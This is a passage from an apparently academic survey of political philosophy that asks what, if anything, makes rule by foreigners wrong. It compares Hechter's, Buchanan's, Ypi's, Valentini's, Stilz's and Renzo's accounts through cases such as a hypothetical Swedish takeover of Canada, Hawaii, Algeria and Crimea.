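The foreign rulers of Iraq met neither of Hechter's conditions. The American-led authority that governed the country from 2003 to 2004 dissolved the army and dismissed senior members of the ruling Baath party, leaving many trained soldiers without pay. Electricity remained scarce, and an insurgency began within months. In the book's conclusion, Hechter cites the invasion as an example of a conquest that made resistance and civil war more likely by damaging a country's infrastructure. Iraq fits his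 theory but would also fit many others, including the simple one that Iraqis objected to the occupation itself.

### Does foreignness itself cost a ruler support?

Foreign rulers have often arrived with an army, so it is hard to tell from the historical record whether people object to the foreigners or to the conquest. In *The Legitimacy of Alien Rulers* (2016), Horne, Ben-Nun Bloom and colleagues, including Hechter, tried to find out with a laboratory experiment that isolated a ruler's alienness from his other characteristics. The American and Israeli college students who took part complied less with alien rulers than with native ones, and the ability to punish did not close the gap.

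These results suggest that the aversion to alien rulers is more than a reaction to conquest or bad treatment. They do not refute Hechter, because he claims that foreigners can earn legitimacy, not that they start level with native rulers. His theory depends mainly on fair treatment, and the researchers tested the effects of alienness and punishment, not whether fair treatment could win people over. A student's compliance in a laboratory is also very different from a people's acceptance of its government over decades.

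Hechter also needs to explain why foreign rulers who are able to govern fairly so often fail to. Most did not govern fairly, even though doing so would seem to serve their own interests, since people obey a legitimate ruler more willingly, which makes governing cheaper.

Hechter says the record of alien rulers is often "lamentable", and that colonial powers mainly wanted markets, labour and raw materials. Occupiers who do not plan to stay have little reason to invest in good government. This helps explain bad government by rulers who never meant to govern fairly, but it is less useful for explaining the failures of those who did. It also leaves open who would give foreign rulers better incentives. In Genoa, the people they ruled provided those incentives. Hechter also speculates about an international market in governance services, in which a country might hire foreign administrators. If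 the country could also dismiss them, it would keep the most important decision for itself.

### Accepting a ruler and having no complaint

Hechter makes a sociological claim about when people come to accept that a ruler has the right to govern them. The moral claim is that the ruler really has that right, so the people have no valid complaint against being ruled. Either claim can be true without the other. For example, people who hear only flattering news about a dictator may revere him, and a town may hate a judge whose rulings are fair.

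Even if Hechter is right about every case, he has explained only why people stop objecting to foreign rule, and they may still have had something to object to. Under Mill's good despot, for example, subjects who have lost interest in public affairs are unlikely to complain about losing control of them. Acceptance still matters, because people who live under a government usually know its faults better than outsiders do, and a government they accept can use less force. But a defender of benevolent alien rule needs a separate argument that the ruler has a right to rule.

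### Buchanan's argument from basic rights

The American philosopher Allen Buchanan gives such an argument in *Political Legitimacy and Democracy* (2002). He asks only whether rulers are morally justified, not whether people believe they are. He defines political power as the attempt to be the only maker and enforcer of laws in a territory. An occupying army can have such power, and Buchanan refuses to assume that it could never be legitimate.

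Buchanan holds that rulers are legitimate if they meet three conditions. They must do a credible job of protecting at least the most basic human rights of everyone under their power, do so by means that respect those same rights, and not have gained power by wrongly deposing a legitimate ruler. Their nationality does not matter. Buchanan does not require the consent of the ruled, because no state has ever had the consent of all its citizens, or is likely to. If lack of consent made foreign governments illegitimate, it would make every domestic government illegitimate too.

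His positive argument starts from the claim that everyone has a limited obligation to help ensure that all people have access to institutions that protect their basic rights, because this is part of treating people with equal concern and respect. He also thinks nobody has a right not to be made to fulfil an obligation that basic. So a ruler who meets the three conditions does not violate people's rights by coercing them in order to maintain such institutions. If the argument works for a benevolent foreign ruler, the people have no complaint about the coercion, not even one that other considerations outweigh.

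Most empires would still be illegitimate under Buchanan's theory. He holds that only a democratic government can be legitimate where the institutions for democratic authorization are available, so a colonial power that could hold elections but does not would fail this test. The third condition protects peoples who already have a legitimate government, which rules out the Swedish takeover of Canada in Valentini's example. But foreigners could rule legitimately if they took over a country with a murderous government, or with none, protected basic rights, and introduced democracy as soon as they could. Even then, Buchanan does not think the people would owe those foreigners obedience, though they might have other good reasons to follow the laws, such as that the laws forbid murder.

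Buchanan developed these ideas into a theory of self-determination in a 2004 book. As Stilz explains it, a people has a claim to self-determination only as a remedy for serious and persistent injustice, such as genocide, and never against a legitimate state. A legitimate state must protect basic rights, including life, subsistence, due process, free expression, and freedom from slavery and religious persecution. If a foreign government protects these rights well enough, the people it rules has no claim to independence.

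Stilz doubts that Buchanan's condition against deposing legitimate rulers would have helped many colonized peoples. Their earlier governments were often sophisticated but were not Western-style states that met Buchanan's standard. Buchanan also suggested 1945 as a cut-off date for past seizures, and the colonizers had already acquired their territories by then. Stilz's main reply is that Buchanan treats citizens only as beneficiaries of their institutions and overlooks their interest in making those institutions.

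### Cosmopolitans who accept the conclusion

Cosmopolitans believe that moral concern and duties do not stop at borders, which makes it awkward for them to object to rulers for being foreign. Some avoid the problem by adding a right of self-determination to their theory. But Weltman (2024), in *Saving cosmopolitanism from colonialism*, observes that a few, including Charles Beitz and Valentini, accept that colonialism is not wrong in itself, and he agrees with them. He does not think this excuses any actual empire. He counts colonial projects among the worst things people have done to each other, and thinks they were wrong because of what they did to people, which he considers reason enough to condemn them.

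Weltman argues that cosmopolitans cannot accept a strong right of self-determination without giving up much of their cosmopolitanism. A people that may refuse even a harmless foreign government may also, it seems, decide whom to admit as members, and so close its borders to most immigrants. Such a right also puts the question of who should decide ahead of what should be done. One could reply that a people might have a right to refuse foreign rulers but not immigrants. Weltman grants that someone could defend both self-determination and open borders, but thinks this would take further argument.

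He also describes imaginary cases of colonialism that might not be wrong. In one, a famine drives a group of Afghans to claim part of Colorado to grow food, and they set up a peaceful democracy there that respects everyone's rights. In another, people whose country climate change has made uninhabitable seize the Isle of Wight after Britain refuses to let them immigrate. He also imagines an international coalition intervening in the United States to stop a genocide.

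These cases are all emergencies, however. A critic of alien rule can agree that the starving Afghans should take the land and still think the Coloradans have lost something they had a right to. The cases therefore do not show whether the takeover wrongs nobody or wrongs people justifiably. A takeover with no emergency, such as Sweden taking over Canada, is a better test. A cosmopolitan who agrees with Weltman has to say that the Canadians would have no complaint as long as the Swedes governed them justly and did no harm in taking over.

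Margaret Moore objects that this view cannot explain a deep intuition that colonial rule wrongs the people under it however the rulers behave, though she herself calls colonialism only contingently unjust. She adds that people often treat its injustice, like that of slavery, as a fixed point from which moral theories should start. Weltman replies that because his theory severely condemns every actual case of colonialism, it is no serious problem if it excuses a few imaginary ones. Moore's comparison has some force, because a theory that objected to slavery only when masters were cruel would miss what is wrong with owning people. But a critic of benevolent alien rule still has to say what a kind foreign government takes from a people, which is less obvious than what a kind master takes from his slaves.

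## Accounts that locate the wrong in imposed and unequal terms

A foreign government might wrong the people it rules through the terms on which it rules them, even if it takes nothing from them. Ypi argues that colonialism is wrong because it creates and upholds a political association that does not offer its members equal and reciprocal terms. The colonizers set the terms, and the colonized have to live under them. On this procedural account, the wrong lies in how people came to share a government and how that government makes its decisions, so it remains even when the decisions are good.

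### Doing without nationhood and land

Ypi wants to give people who reject nationalism but still condemn colonialism a reason for condemning it. She doesn't rely on the common objections that colonialism robs a nation of its independence or a people of its land, but she doesn't try to refute nationalism either. She concedes that if these readers find her reason unconvincing, the nationalists may have a point.

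Ypi also objects to territorial rights because colonizers often found theories of them useful. According to one theory, people acquire land by using it. The eighteenth-century jurist Emer de Vattel argued on this basis that the hunters and herders of North America took up more land than they needed, so more crowded nations could lawfully settle there. Counting hunting as a use of land would not solve the problem, because under such theories owners must usually leave enough for others, so needy settlers could still claim a share. According to another theory, territory belongs to whoever governs it justly, so colonizers can claim it by saying they would govern more justly than the native people do. Buchanan tried to block this argument by forbidding the overthrow of legitimate rulers. Ypi replies that he first has to say what makes a ruler legitimate, and if the answer is again that the ruler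 governs justly, the colonizers' argument still works.

Ferguson and Veneziani (2020), in *Territorial rights and colonial wrongs*, defend the older view that colonizers violated rights that indigenous peoples had acquired in their land, and they compare taking that land to theft. An account that treats stolen land as a side issue seems to miss what many indigenous people most complain about. But a benevolent ruler would leave everyone's land alone. Ferguson and Veneziani say that such a ruler could still violate rights of jurisdiction grounded in the ownership of land. Their argument works only if owning land can give people authority to make laws, and Buchanan, among others, treats ownership and jurisdiction as quite different.

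### An offer that a people can refuse

Ypi bases her own account on Immanuel Kant's work. Kant thought that anyone may visit a foreign country and propose dealings with its inhabitants, but may not force dealings on them. He condemned the European companies that brought soldiers to the East Indies under the pretext of setting up trading posts, and he thought China and Japan had been wise to restrict such visitors.

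Ypi concludes from this that when two separate groups come into contact, they must avoid hostility, negotiate as equals and set up a political association in which both have a say. She leaves open how close the association should be. A group that refuses a fair offer may be acting wrongly, but nobody may force it to accept, because an offer backed by force is a threat.

The group's consent must also be genuine. In 1840 Maori chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi with a representative of Queen Victoria, and Britain annexed New Zealand. In the English text, the chiefs ceded "all the rights and powers of Sovereignty". In the Maori text, they gave up the government of their land, while the Queen promised to protect the "unqualified exercise of their chieftainship", which sounds much like sovereignty. Ypi suspects bad faith, and thinks people exaggerate how much cultural differences explain such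 treaties. William Penn, the founder of Pennsylvania, for example, negotiated successfully with the Lenape and the Susquehannock, using mediators who had learned their customs.

On Ypi's view, colonizers can do wrong by imposing a political association on people or by denying some of its members an equal say. Most empires did both, but she thinks the imposition is wrong even if it leaves people better governed. She imagines parents who have forced their daughter to marry a drunken bully. They regret it, end the marriage, and force her to marry a richer and kinder man, again giving her no say. In the same way, a foreign power that replaces a native tyrant with a decent government wrongs the people by imposing it. Ypi does not say that the foreign power must stay out, since the improvement might outweigh the wrong.

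### Sweden, Canada and the contented slave

Valentini illustrates each part of this account with an example. In one, Sweden peacefully takes over Canada and everyone in the new state has an equal vote, so the terms are equal but imposed. Canadians outnumber Swedes by about four to one and could win control of its parliament at the first election, but nobody asked them whether they wanted to join the state.

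Her example of an unequal structure is a slave who freely agreed to have a master and is no worse off, because the master is benevolent and protects him. Nobody imposed this relationship, but many people would still object to it because the master has the final say in everything. A people that voted to let a foreign king rule it absolutely would be in much the same position.

### Whom did the Swedes wrong?

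Valentini finds Ypi's account intuitively appealing, but argues that it depends on an ambiguity in "a people", which can mean either a set of individuals or a collective agent. Ypi moves between the two meanings, and Valentini thinks the account fails on either one.

If the Swedes wronged the individual Canadians by governing them without their consent, then the police wrong a violent attacker when they stop him, since he never agreed to let them. Limiting the objection to lasting institutions, as one might on Ypi's behalf, doesn't avoid this problem, because the attacker lives under lasting institutions too and might accept only laws that let him hurt whomever he likes. Most other citizens haven't consented to their governments either. If the lack of consent made Dutch rule in South Africa wrong, then the Dutch government commits the same wrong today in the Netherlands.

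Ypi anticipates this difficulty. She replies that citizens of an ordinary state are normally equal under its laws and equally able to change them. She compares them to children in a family, who did not choose the household but will one day help to run it. Valentini answers that no real state gives its citizens equal power over the law. An American president, for example, has far more of it than a voter. If equal legal rights are enough, then the Swedes met that standard, because they gave the Canadians those rights.

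Ypi also suggests that just laws follow the will of the people who live under them. But in every democracy majorities pass laws that minorities oppose, as would have happened in an independent Scotland. If people instead had to endorse only their membership of the state, not its laws, a handful of Swedish anarchists would be enough to make Sweden guilty of a colonial wrong in its own territory.

An alternative account, on which the Swedes wronged Canada itself as a collective agent, would also protect tyrannies, because they can be collective agents too. If nobody may take over a collective without its consent, a foreign power would need a dictatorship's permission to replace it, even if the dictator's subjects longed for the change. Valentini rejects this because she is a normative individualist, someone who thinks groups matter morally only because they serve the legitimate interests of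 individual people. A dictator's officials have no legitimate interest in keeping the state going.

Ypi could say that only reasonably just collectives have a right to refuse. This would protect Canada but leave unjust societies open to takeover, and she insists that taking them over is also wrong. She defends that claim by pointing to the members of such a society, whom one government denied a voice and another is now forcing into a new union, so her argument again depends on the missing consent of individuals.

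### Was there ever a procedural wrong?

Valentini sketches two ways to conclude that colonialism has no distinctive procedural wrong. One is to hold that a state matters only as a means to just relations among its members. On this view, if the Swedes maintain those relations equally well, the Canadians have lost nothing that matters. Valentini explains the feeling that they have lost something as a mistaken reaction. Real takeovers are usually violent, so people have good reason to condemn takeovers in general, and they extend this reaction to a harmless but very unlikely case.

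The other way accepts that the Swedes wrong the Canadians. People may have an interest in seeing their institutions as their own work, as Stilz argues, or in not being treated with disrespect. Valentini thinks breaking a community's accepted rules is usually disrespectful, even when the rules are arbitrary, as when a visitor to Britain jumps a queue. A country's decision-making procedures are also accepted rules, and the Swedes have ignored them. But these interests are legitimate only in a reasonably just society. Valentini believes many colonized societies, perhaps all, fell short of that standard, so their conquerors rarely if ever committed this particular wrong, whatever other wrongs they committed.

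Valentini adds that the colonizers' own societies were probably no better. If so, a foreign power that peacefully annexed Victorian Britain would not have committed the wrong either. This is a reason to doubt her condition, because people in an unjust society may have a strong interest in reforming it themselves. The British did so over the following decades, and many would have resented foreigners doing it for them. Valentini could accept that interest and still say that people suffering under the injustice have a stronger interest in ending it quickly. But then the takeover would be a justified wrong rather than no wrong at all.

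### Wronging people together

Van Wietmarschen (2018), in *The Colonized and the Wrong of Colonialism*, argues that Valentini overlooks the possibility that the colonizer stands in an unequal relationship to the colonized people as a plurality, that is, to all of them together. Something can be true of people together without being true of each of them, and without requiring a group mind. For example, a crowd can surround a building even though nobody in it does so alone and the crowd may have no will of its own.

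If colonizers wrong people in this way, a critic of colonialism does not have to show that every government needs the consent of every citizen, or that a state matters apart from its members. Van Wietmarschen admits that the proposal raises new questions. One is presumably which people belong to the plurality. Canadians together seem to have a complaint against Sweden, but so might the people of any region that regularly loses national elections, and most such regions are not under colonial rule.

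### Against their will

Renzo repairs the other half of the dilemma by suggesting that the wrong is ruling people against their will, which is different from ruling them without their consent. Neither the French nor the Algerians had a real chance to consent to the French state. But most French people endorse their membership of it and support its institutions, while most Algerians rejected their membership. Renzo thinks this is probably what Ypi meant, since she describes consent as an imperfect guide to what people want.

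The repair separates French rule in France from French rule in Algeria, but Valentini's anarchists are still living under the Swedish state against their will. A possible answer, suggested by Renzo's reference to what "most" people endorse, is that the wrong occurs only when a large part of a group rejects the association. This would fit well with van Wietmarschen's idea that colonizers wrong people together. However, a people that came to endorse foreign rule would no longer have this complaint, and Hechter thinks that fair and effective foreign rulers can win such endorsement.

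Renzo himself rejects the repaired account because of Crimea. Russia defended its annexation of Crimea by citing a referendum in which, officially, 96.77 per cent of voters had favoured joining Russia. Renzo considers the result unreliable, partly because Russian troops had secured the peninsula before the vote. He treats the annexation as forced association but not as colonialism. If he is right, forced association cannot be what is distinctively wrong with colonialism. He looks for the distinctive wrong in damage to a community's ability to shape its own future.

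The example was clearer when Renzo used it in 2019, because he could say then that no commentator had called the annexation colonial. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, many people have called Russian policy there colonial.

Crimea is also a problem only for someone seeking a wrong unique to colonialism. Ferguson and Veneziani agree with Valentini that there is no such wrong. They look for a constitutive wrong, one that every case of colonialism involves, whether or not other practices involve it too. Trespass is a wrong in every burglary, for example, and burglars are not excused because poachers also trespass. Ypi places colonialism in a family of wrongs that includes apartheid and the oppression of minorities. A critic of alien rule can therefore accept that France wronged the Algerians in the same way that Russia wronged the Crimeans.

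### Room for settlers

The philosopher Cara Nine objects that Ypi's account could allow settler colonialism. Weltman, in *Colonialism, Injustices of the Past, and the Hole in Nine*, restates her argument with the example of Val and Adrien, who have agreed to build a cinema on a plot of land. If they must treat a newcomer as an equal, the newcomer can reopen their agreement. On a larger scale, settlers could arrive in a country and demand a say in how its people use the land.

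The opening exists because Ypi treats attachments to land as preferences. She compares them to a friend's liking for red clothes, which is a reason to give the friend something red but does not show that red is the only colour worth wearing. In negotiations, an indigenous people's long-standing use of a valley would have no more weight than the settlers' plans for it. If the settlers outnumbered the indigenous people and everyone had one vote, the settlers could probably get their way. Nine would close the opening by giving independent weight to the obligations that residents already have to each other.

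Weltman agrees that the opening exists, but thinks Nine's solution has its own gap. Nine holds that it would be wrong for Germany to colonize Guatemala because Guatemalans already have political ties that Germans have no right to ignore. But those ties developed in a state that grew out of Spanish colonization. If they count regardless of their origin, Nine seems to have legitimized the results of past colonialism. If they count only after someone has put the old injustice right, her view does not protect countries where nobody has. Nine has elsewhere rejected the idea that colonial injustice simply lapses with time, so she cannot easily say that it no longer matters.

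Nine could reply that Guatemalans may have obligations to each other under institutions that nobody had a right to impose on their ancestors. But settlers also acquire obligations to each other, often within a few years of landing, so she would need to explain why the settlers' obligations did not count as soon as they arose.

Weltman would keep the opening in Ypi's account and judge each takeover by whether it promotes justice. He argues that if he were starving while others used their land to grow peonies, he could justifiably start a potato farm there. Ypi can accept this much, because she allows desperate newcomers to use land that the residents can spare, provided the arrangement stays provisional. But she denies that they may found political institutions on it, and hunger is a poor reason to let someone make the laws.

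### When the imposed terms are equal

Ypi objects to both imposition and inequality, but Weltman argues in his defence of cosmopolitanism that only the imposition can make colonialism wrong in every case. The United States annexed Hawaii in 1898 and made it a state in 1959. Even if it had granted statehood and full citizenship at once, Ypi would still have to condemn the annexation. Her forced-marriage example supports this reading, since the parents do wrong by forcing their daughter even if the marriage turns out to be equal. Weltman concludes that Ypi is relying on a people's right to political self-determination, and that her ideal of equal terms adds nothing to it.

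He seems to be right about the imposition. Ypi could answer that imposing terms on people itself treats them as unequal, but she would then have to explain why the same is not true of every state that taxes people who never agreed to join it.

Ypi's treatment of present-day cases also suggests that the wrong of imposition can fade. She thinks France now commits no injustice against Guadeloupe and Martinique, former colonies whose people are full French citizens with representatives in Paris. The Swedes might therefore wrong the Canadians who lived through the takeover, but not their grandchildren. But she thinks the wrong can also continue after independence, because a former colony may still depend on its old ruler for almost everything. This counts against the claim in *The Fundamental Wrong of Colonialism* (Agrawal and Buchanan 2025) that accounts like hers make neocolonialism unintelligible.

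Ypi's objection to unequal structures is stronger. It does not depend on how one describes a people, because each person without an equal say has a complaint, and Valentini accepts that colonial governments were wrong in this way. Bufacchi's *Colonialism, Injustice, and Arbitrariness* helps explain why ruling kindly would not remove this wrong. He studies the English sugar colonies in the Caribbean and argues that their violence exposed the colonizers' arbitrary power over the colonized. He criticizes both Ypi and Valentini for treating such violence as incidental. People under a benevolent governor would still have to rely on his restraint, even though he would never use that power cruelly.

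The same is true of people under a benevolent native king, however, so this objection does not explain what is wrong with being ruled by foreigners in particular. Foreign rulers could also meet the objection by giving everyone an equal vote in a common state, as the Swedes did. A critic who still objects has to explain why the Canadians' refusal to join should count for more than a Swedish anarchist's refusal to belong. Equal terms cannot explain this, because the Canadians and the anarchist both have them. The Canadians' refusal would count for more if governing themselves together, as Canadians, mattered to them in a way that voting in a larger state could not replace.

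## Accounts that locate the wrong in lost collective agency

Most colonial subjects had no vote on who governed them, so one simple answer to what they lost is democracy. John Plamenatz, an Oxford political theorist, gave this answer on the first page of *On Alien Rule and Self-Government* (1960). He reasoned that if governments should answer to the people they govern, then one people does wrong by imposing its rule on another: "Alien rule and democracy are clearly incompatible." In "Two Minds" (*The Spectator*, 1960), the philosopher Richard Wollheim praised the book for distinguishing the standards people used to judge whether colonies were fit for self-government, and for asking whether they expected the new states to be democratic or merely efficient.

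The democratic view does not need a theory of what a people is, because the complaint belongs to each person without a vote. A foreign government can answer that complaint by giving everyone a vote, but not simply by governing well.

### Votes for the Libyans

Stilz tests the democratic view with an invented ending to the Libyan revolution of 2011. France overthrows Muammar Qaddafi itself instead of supporting the rebels, then annexes Libya and governs it justly. The Libyans become French citizens with equal rights. Unlike the Canadians in Valentini's example, they had no democracy to lose, and Buchanan's rule against deposing legitimate governments would not protect Qaddafi. Stilz still thinks France wrongs the Libyans, who may prefer to keep a political community of their own.

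A democrat could object that the annexation itself was undemocratic, even if everything after it was fair. Stilz therefore adds a referendum in which everyone in France and Libya votes as a single electorate, and the French majority carries it. The Libyans have no separate vote, but an individual's right to vote does not determine who else should be voting. The democrat also cannot complain that each Libyan has lost too much influence, because sharing decisions with about 72 million people instead of 6 million would leave each Libyan with roughly as much influence as a German has.

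The example has some historical support. Ireland elected members of the British House of Commons from 1801 until independence in 1922, and in the 1950s France gave full citizenship and the vote to all adults in Algeria. Stilz notes that people at the time widely saw both independence movements as just, which is hard to explain if the only wrong was the lack of a vote.

A democrat could answer that equality came late in both countries. Catholics could not sit in the British Parliament until 1829, and Algerians got equal voting rights only in 1958, four years into a war of independence. This answer works better for Algeria than for Ireland, where most householders had the vote from 1885 and nationalists won most of the seats at every general election until 1918. They used those seats to ask for a parliament in Dublin, but in 1886 a House of Commons majority drawn mostly from the rest of the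 kingdom voted the proposal down. The nationalists objected to having the question decided by the voters of the whole kingdom rather than by those of Ireland.

### Makers and takers

Stilz explains that complaint by distinguishing two ways people relate to their institutions. They are "takers" when they benefit from courts, police and schools, and "makers" when they create and sustain those institutions together. Buchanan's theory protects people only as takers, and the democratic view reduces a maker to someone with a vote. Stilz defends the associative account, on which colonial rule is wrong because the people who sustain its institutions cannot affirm them.

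The account borrows from the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel, who thought freedom had an objective and a subjective side. People are objectively free when institutions protect their basic rights. To be subjectively free, they must also experience the work of maintaining those institutions as their own, not as something an alien power makes them do.

Stilz counts ordinary citizens as makers of their state because no police force could compel everyone all the time. Governments depend on millions of people who obey the law, pay taxes and cooperate with officials more or less willingly. Following the philosopher Christopher Kutz, Stilz treats this as a joint action, in which people do their parts because they see them as contributing to something they are doing together. They do not have to agree with every policy, or even pay much attention. Stilz, for example, skips faculty-wide meetings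 and cannot name all the deans, but would be upset if the university merged with another, even on the same terms of employment. And if a dean overruled a department's choice of a new colleague, even members who had personally wanted the dean's candidate could feel disrespected.

Stilz sets two conditions for a state's claim to rule a population. First, its institutions must be minimally just, which means they protect basic rights, including personal security, subsistence and the freedom to form and express political opinions. Second, most citizens must actually affirm their cooperation with those rights protected. A benevolent foreign ruler meets the first condition by definition but may fail the second.

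Affirmation has practical value because governments use less force on people who cooperate willingly. Stilz also thinks it valuable in itself, because it lets people see their institutions as their own creation. Tourists in Brazil need some law to follow, but if Argentina annexed the country, Argentine law would serve them just as well. Brazilians who valued what they had built together would not be so indifferent. Some people regard their own state as a tourist might, such as Albert Einstein, who reportedly compared his allegiance to a relationship with a life insurance company. Stilz concedes that if most people felt like Einstein, the objection to a reformed empire would be much weaker, but expects that most would protest against even a benevolent annexation.

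Ypi objects to how colonizers formed the association, while Stilz objects to its continuing. Nearly every state began partly in conquest, and nobody thinks France must give up Languedoc because it conquered the region in the thirteenth century. But a violent past can make it reasonable for people to reject even a reformed government. Stilz compares them to the wife of a former alcoholic, who may reasonably want to leave even though he is now sober, loving and sorry. Scots and Quebecers who want independence have no comparable history of oppression, so Stilz gives them a weaker claim, which a federal arrangement might satisfy.

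The account permits more foreign rule than one might expect. If a repressive local regime replaced a colonial power, people would lose the freedoms they need to affirm anything. In such cases Stilz puts basic rights first, so foreign rule can be provisionally legitimate until the people can sustain minimally just institutions. This is hard to reconcile with Resolution 1514, under which inadequate preparedness should never be a pretext for delaying independence. As a safeguard, the colonizer may not judge its own subjects' readiness. An impartial international body should do that and, ideally, run the transition too. Such a body may be hard to find, as the League's mandates commission, which included former colonial administrators, suggests.

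### What the Hawaiians voted for

Hawaii is Stilz's main example of a conquest that people later came to affirm. American plantation owners overthrew the Hawaiian queen in 1893, and annexation followed five years later. Stilz thinks there was then a case for restoring the monarchy, but that there was no longer any reason to restore independence once the planters had lost their political power, discrimination against Hawaiians had eased, and voters had overwhelmingly approved statehood. Stilz dates the vote to 1954 and puts the majority at 93 per cent, but it took place in June 1959, and about 94 per cent voted in favour.

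The wording of the ballot matters more than the date, because voters could choose statehood or remain a territory but could not choose independence. Decades of immigration had also made Native Hawaiians a minority. The result is good evidence that residents preferred statehood to territorial status, but much weaker evidence that the people whose kingdom the planters had overthrown now affirmed American rule. Some of their descendants still campaign for sovereignty. Stilz recommends testing claims to independence through a series of well-supervised plebiscites, looking for a majority that lasts. It seems fair to ask for similar evidence before concluding that such a claim has lapsed.

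### Deciding as a community

Renzo locates the wrong in what foreign rulers do to a community's ability to make decisions. Citizens who are committed to deciding things together have the same kind of interest as the parents in his example, whom an outsider overrules. Outsiders wrong the citizens by taking the decision away, even if some like the result. To Valentini's question about whom colonialism wrongs, Renzo answers that it wrongs the community, but only because it wrongs the individuals who have that interest.

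Renzo calls this an interactional account, because a community acts as a group through the way its members interact. They vote, pay taxes and cooperate with officials, understanding that they are taking part in a common enterprise. He does not think the enterprise has to be democratic, since members might support a religious or charismatic leader who decides for them.

To be self-determining, a community must be able to act as a group (the agency condition), and its decisions must come from its own members (the authorship condition). Renzo illustrates the difference by comparing someone in a coma, who cannot act, with someone under hypnosis, who can act but whose actions have another person as their author. Annexation resembles the coma because the conquered community stops existing as a separate agent, and its members take part, if at all, in the conqueror's politics. Colonial rule resembles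 the hypnosis because the colony still has its own laws, taxes and officials, but outsiders decide what it does.

This explains why Sweden's takeover of Canada seems wrong without seeming exactly colonial. The Swedes dissolve the Canadian political community instead of giving it orders. Renzo would call that annexation, but it damages the same interest in deciding together.

Indirect rule fails the authorship condition too, even at its best. In 1926 Donald Cameron, the British governor of Tanganyika, set up a system of native authorities, saying he hoped to bring the inhabitants into their own government. Renzo calls the hope unrealistic, but thinks Cameron would have wronged the Tanganyikans even if he had fulfilled it. British officials would still have helped make the laws, so the Tanganyikans would not have been their sole authors, just as a partly hypnotized person is not the sole author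 of his choices.

Renzo adds that colonial rulers control a community by right, or at least claim to. A foreign power could also control a country by bribing its ministers or rigging its elections, but the victims could then demand an apology and compensation. A colony under its ruler's legal authority has no such claim, and cannot sign treaties with anyone else. Threats differ from both kinds of control, because a country that accepts a bad trade agreement to escape an embargo, or to get a loan it desperately needs, still makes its own choice, though a coerced one. Renzo compares it to an employee who opens the office safe because a robber has threatened his children, rather than one who opens it under hypnosis.

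The hypnosis comparison is not entirely apt because colonized people, unlike hypnotized people, often knew what they wanted. The Taiwanese who petitioned Tokyo for a legislature had made up their minds, but the Japanese government ignored them. They were more like a competent adult whom a court has wrongly placed under a guardian. He can still think and object, but the guardian decides for him. This comparison preserves both parts of Renzo's account, that someone else makes the decision and that the person it concerns has no standing to refuse.

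Many colonized peoples had lived under native tyrants, and so had no say in their government to lose. Renzo replies that a hypnotist who takes over another hypnotist's victim also wrongs the victim. He considers native tyranny a different wrong, a malfunction within the community in which a few members have gained too much influence over its decisions. He also says that outsiders must respect a group's decisions only if the group is reasonably just. This is compatible with his reply if a tyrant's decrees deserve no respect but the tyrant's subjects keep their interest in governing themselves. Foreigners could then remove the tyrant without wronging the people, but would wrong them by taking his place.

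### Making Frenchmen

Hypnosis is a better comparison for forced assimilation, which Renzo treats as a second way of subjecting one community's will to another's. In the late nineteenth century, France offered full citizenship to Africans in its colonies who converted to Christianity and adopted French customs. An *assimilé* in Senegal lived under French law, gave up polygamy and was expected to think in French. Arthur Girault, whose manual was used to train colonial administrators, wrote that natives who could not be made into Frenchmen were exterminated or pushed back.

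Renzo also cites Frantz Fanon, the psychiatrist and anti-colonial writer, on a detention centre at Berrouaghia during the Algerian war. Prisoners had to shout for hours that they did not belong to the independence movement, and later that they were French. Renzo argues that giving people the vote after treating them like this only tightens the ruler's control, because the ruler has manipulated the opinions they express.

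This is convincing about Berrouaghia, but less so about Senegal. People can adopt a ruler's language and ideas and still use them for their own purposes. In 1914, for example, voters in the colony's coastal towns elected Blaise Diagne, the first Black African to sit in the French Chamber of Deputies, and he used the position to secure their citizenship.

### A nationalist alternative

Margalit and Raz (1990), in *National Self-Determination*, start from culture instead of political cooperation. On their account, peoples differ from groups with no plausible claim to a state, such as readers of fiction or supporters of Tottenham Football Club, in having a common culture that covers many parts of life, from language and work to family customs. People who grow up in such a group acquire tastes and ambitions from it, belong partly because other members recognize them, and treat membership as an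 important part of who they are. Since leaving one culture for another is slow and painful, an individual's well-being is tied to the group's. Margalit and Raz consider this connection central to the case for self-determination, but they hold that self-government itself has only instrumental value. Their view therefore makes it harder than Stilz's or Renzo's does to fault a foreign ruler who looks after the culture as well as its own members could. They add that a people who have just been invaded can demand their territory back simply because states may not settle disputes by force. That would be enough to condemn the Swedes, but it doesn't help a people whom foreigners have ruled for generations.

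### When the ruler wins people over

If Hechter is right that fair and effective foreign rulers can win people over, Stilz has to concede that such rulers no longer wrong anyone by ruling once the people genuinely affirm their rule. On Renzo's account, a governor who takes instructions from abroad still wrongs the community even if he is popular, because the community has not made its own laws. But Renzo allows a community to support a leader who decides for it, so he might accept a foreigner whom the people had chosen and could dismiss, like the podestà of Genoa.

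Rulers also influence what people think of them. Stilz says that affirmation doesn't count if it comes from fear or indoctrination, so people need security, subsistence and freedom of speech before their support carries much weight. This rules out the methods used at Berrouaghia, but it does not obviously rule out a benevolent foreign ruler who leaves the press free, builds good schools, and teaches two generations of children, in the ruler's language, that the union has served them well. Many states did much the same at home. In France, for example, schoolteachers discouraged Breton and Occitan. If such teaching invalidates support for a foreign government, it would seem to invalidate much of the support for native governments too.

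Whether people support a ruler is easier to judge if they were able to reject it. They would need to be free to found parties that campaigned for independence, and to vote on independence itself. A ruler that allowed this and kept winning would have a good claim to the people's support, but it would then be governing with their permission.

Chan (2024), in *Critical Inquiry of Anna Stilz's Account of Decolonization*, doubts that affirmation has value in itself. People can affirm immoral projects, and their enthusiasm does not seem to make those projects better. Stilz can reply that affirmation counts only where institutions are minimally just. But as Stilz words it, that condition protects only the basic rights of members. A community of settlers could respect one another's rights while driving other people off their land, so the condition would have to protect outsiders too.

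### Which people?

Stilz denies that a people exists before it has political institutions. People become one by cooperating in institutions and coming to affirm that cooperation, so Belgians, Indians and Canadians qualify without sharing a single national culture. A colonized group can qualify through a local government or an independence movement that represents the territory's inhabitants. This avoids sorting people by ancestry, but it gives rulers some influence over who counts. Colonial powers drew many of the borders within which independence movements later formed, and a ruler who breaks up every organization may prevent its subjects from becoming a people. Stilz could answer that such repression gives them a claim on other grounds, but that answer would be harder to apply to a gentler ruler who only governed each district separately.

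Stilz gives two reasons why dissenters, such as the Swedish anarchists whom Valentini used against Ypi, have no claim to self-determination. First, everyone has a duty of justice to live under some minimally just state, so people who reject every possible state are refusing to do their duty. Second, a claim to self-determination requires a territory and representative institutions, so scattered individuals cannot set up a government. The second reason shows why it would be impractical to give dispersed dissenters what they want, but not that they are any less alienated than people who happen to live next to each other.

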